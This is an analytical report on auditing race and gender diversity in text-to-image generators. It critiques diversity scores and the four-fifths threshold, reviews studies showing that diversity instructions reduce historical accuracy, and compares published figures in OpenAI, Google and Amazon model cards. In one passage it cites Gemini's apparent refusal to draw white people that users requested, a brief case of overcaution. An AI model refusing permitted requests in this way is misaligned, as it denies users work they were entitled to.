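A diversity score that uses equal shares as its reference would have rewarded the historical errors. A system that draws the US Founding Fathers as six races in equal numbers scores 1, while one that accurately draws them all as white scores 0.17.

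Replacing equal shares with the historical mix only partly fixes this. If the reference is 100% white, KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as one person of another race appears, and the diversity score drops to 0. A set with one such image in 100 then gets the same score as a set with no white people at all. Total variation distance distinguishes the two sets, giving them scores of 0.99 and 0.

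Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested the problem on 756 groups of people from historical events. They used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to record which races or genders were present in each group and which was most common. Two annotators checked 130 entries and judged about 93% correct.

Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw each group, with and without an instruction to make the group diverse. FairFace then labelled the faces. The table shows DALL·E 3's results for race. "Races correct" is the share of seven races that were correctly present or absent.

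| Prompt | Most common race, accuracy | Races correct | Extra races per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The diversity instruction made the images less accurate, and a second instruction with different wording had almost the same effect. Accuracy fell less for Stable Diffusion, where the share of races depicted correctly dropped from 63.7% to between 58.6% and 60.8%.

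The 1.3 extra races without any instruction may partly come from labelling errors, because FairFace can add a race to a group by mislabelling one face. The increase after the instruction is better evidence, since the same classifier labelled both sets of images.

Wan and colleagues report that the instructions increased the departure from the true level of diversity by 182% on average. That average overstates the effect on race, where the increases for DALL·E 3 were 50% and 63%, because it includes increases of over 300% for gender, which started from a much lower level. One of the two gender results is identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, so it may be a copying error.

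The last row of the table suggests that accuracy and diversity do not have to conflict. Before DALL·E 3 generated the images, a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added the facts to the prompt. The resulting images were slightly more accurate than those with no diversity instruction. For an audit, this means scoring historical prompts separately, against the historical record.

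OpenAI reports a test of this kind. It uses prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which every person should belong to the same group, and measures how often the images match. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o scored 97%. The test does not cover historical groups that were partly mixed, where a system could show too much variety or too little.

### Whether following the request is part of fairness

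Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people is a different kind of failure, because the users had said whom they wanted. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from TikTok, cites Gemini as evidence that fairness should include showing the group named in the prompt. It therefore measures both an alignment error, the share of images in which the classifier's label differs from the requested group, and a bias score for how far the mix of groups departs from equal shares.

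This is a convincing addition to Yamani and Baslyman's framework. Their inclusion score doesn't take race into account, so a system asked for Indian doctors could generate white doctors and still receive the maximum score.

However, measuring alignment error would not have caught the images of Black Nazi soldiers, because a prompt for a German soldier of 1943 does not specify a race. An audit needs to test both explicit requests and historical prompts.

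Jin and colleagues tested nine systems on 246 prompts, with 100 images per prompt. The systems usually drew the requested gender, with error rates ranging from 0.2% to 6.8% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. For skin tone, the error rates were between 49% and 75%.

Jin and colleagues attribute the skin-tone errors to inaccurate captions in the training data, but the measure probably causes some of them. Prompts such as "an Asian firefighter" name a race, while the classifier assigns one of five skin-tone bands. Asian people have many skin tones, so an accurate image can count as an error.

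### Thresholds borrowed from employment law

No law or technical standard appears to set a numerical threshold for the mix of people in generated images. Jin and colleagues take their threshold from the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough test for discrimination in hiring. Under that rule, an employer's practices look suspect if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest the rule as a possible basis for a lower bound.

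The analogy is loose because the original rule compares the share of applicants hired from each group, and an image generator has no applicants. Jin and colleagues reinterpret the rule to mean that each group's share may differ from its reference share by up to 20%. For two genders, the possible thresholds allow very different results:

| Rule | Men allowed |
|---|---|
| Diversity score of at least 0.70 | 11–89% |
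| Within 20% of an equal share | 40–60% |
| Smaller group at least four fifths of the larger | 44–56% |

Jin and colleagues' version is more lenient than the four-fifths ratio because it accepts a 40/60 split, where the smaller share is only two thirds of the larger. They also apply the 20% limit in two ways that can give different results. With six races, the limit on each group's share requires every race to have between 13.3% and 20% of the images, but the limit on the overall bias score would allow one race to fall to 1% if the others shared the rest equally.

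The paper concludes that most of the nine systems fail, but its own results show that all nine do. The lowest bias scores were 0.36 for gender and 0.44 for skin tone, both above the limit of 0.2. A threshold that every system fails can still be a useful goal, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's March 2025 card gives unusually detailed figures on who appears in generated images. It reports each group's share, how often a prompt produced more than one gender or race in 20 attempts, and the entropy of the shares, from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares).

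| Prompts about one person | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Gender entropy | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Prompts that produced more than one race | 52% | 85% |
| Race entropy | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The overall share of men, 79%, makes 4o look more balanced than it was for a typical prompt. If every prompt had a 79% chance of producing a man, about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders in 20 attempts, but 54% produced only one. The entropy also suggests this imbalance. Pooling all the images would give 0.74, so the published 0.27 is presumably an average over individual prompts. A 95:5 split would give about the same value.

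Counting the prompts that produced both genders is also a lenient measure, because a prompt that yields 19 men and one woman counts the same as one that yields ten of each. Unlike a pooled share, it shows whether a user can expect to see any variety by trying again.

OpenAI's later cards, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, test whether safeguards block harmful images, such as sexual or violent ones, but do not report comparable figures for the gender or race of the people drawn.

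Google's recent cards do not report it either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) mainly report which system's images people preferred. Both promote "historically accurate scenes", but neither reports a test of whether the people in those scenes have the right race or gender. The only diversity measure the 2026 card mentions is for the style of "non-natural images".

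AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas*, a service card for Amazon's image generator, leaves the standard of fairness to whoever evaluates the images. Developers may run demographic tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot use unpublished tests to compare systems or check whether a new version is more skewed. If developers published each group's share of the images for every prompt, along with the number of images and the labelling method, readers could apply their own reference distribution and threshold.
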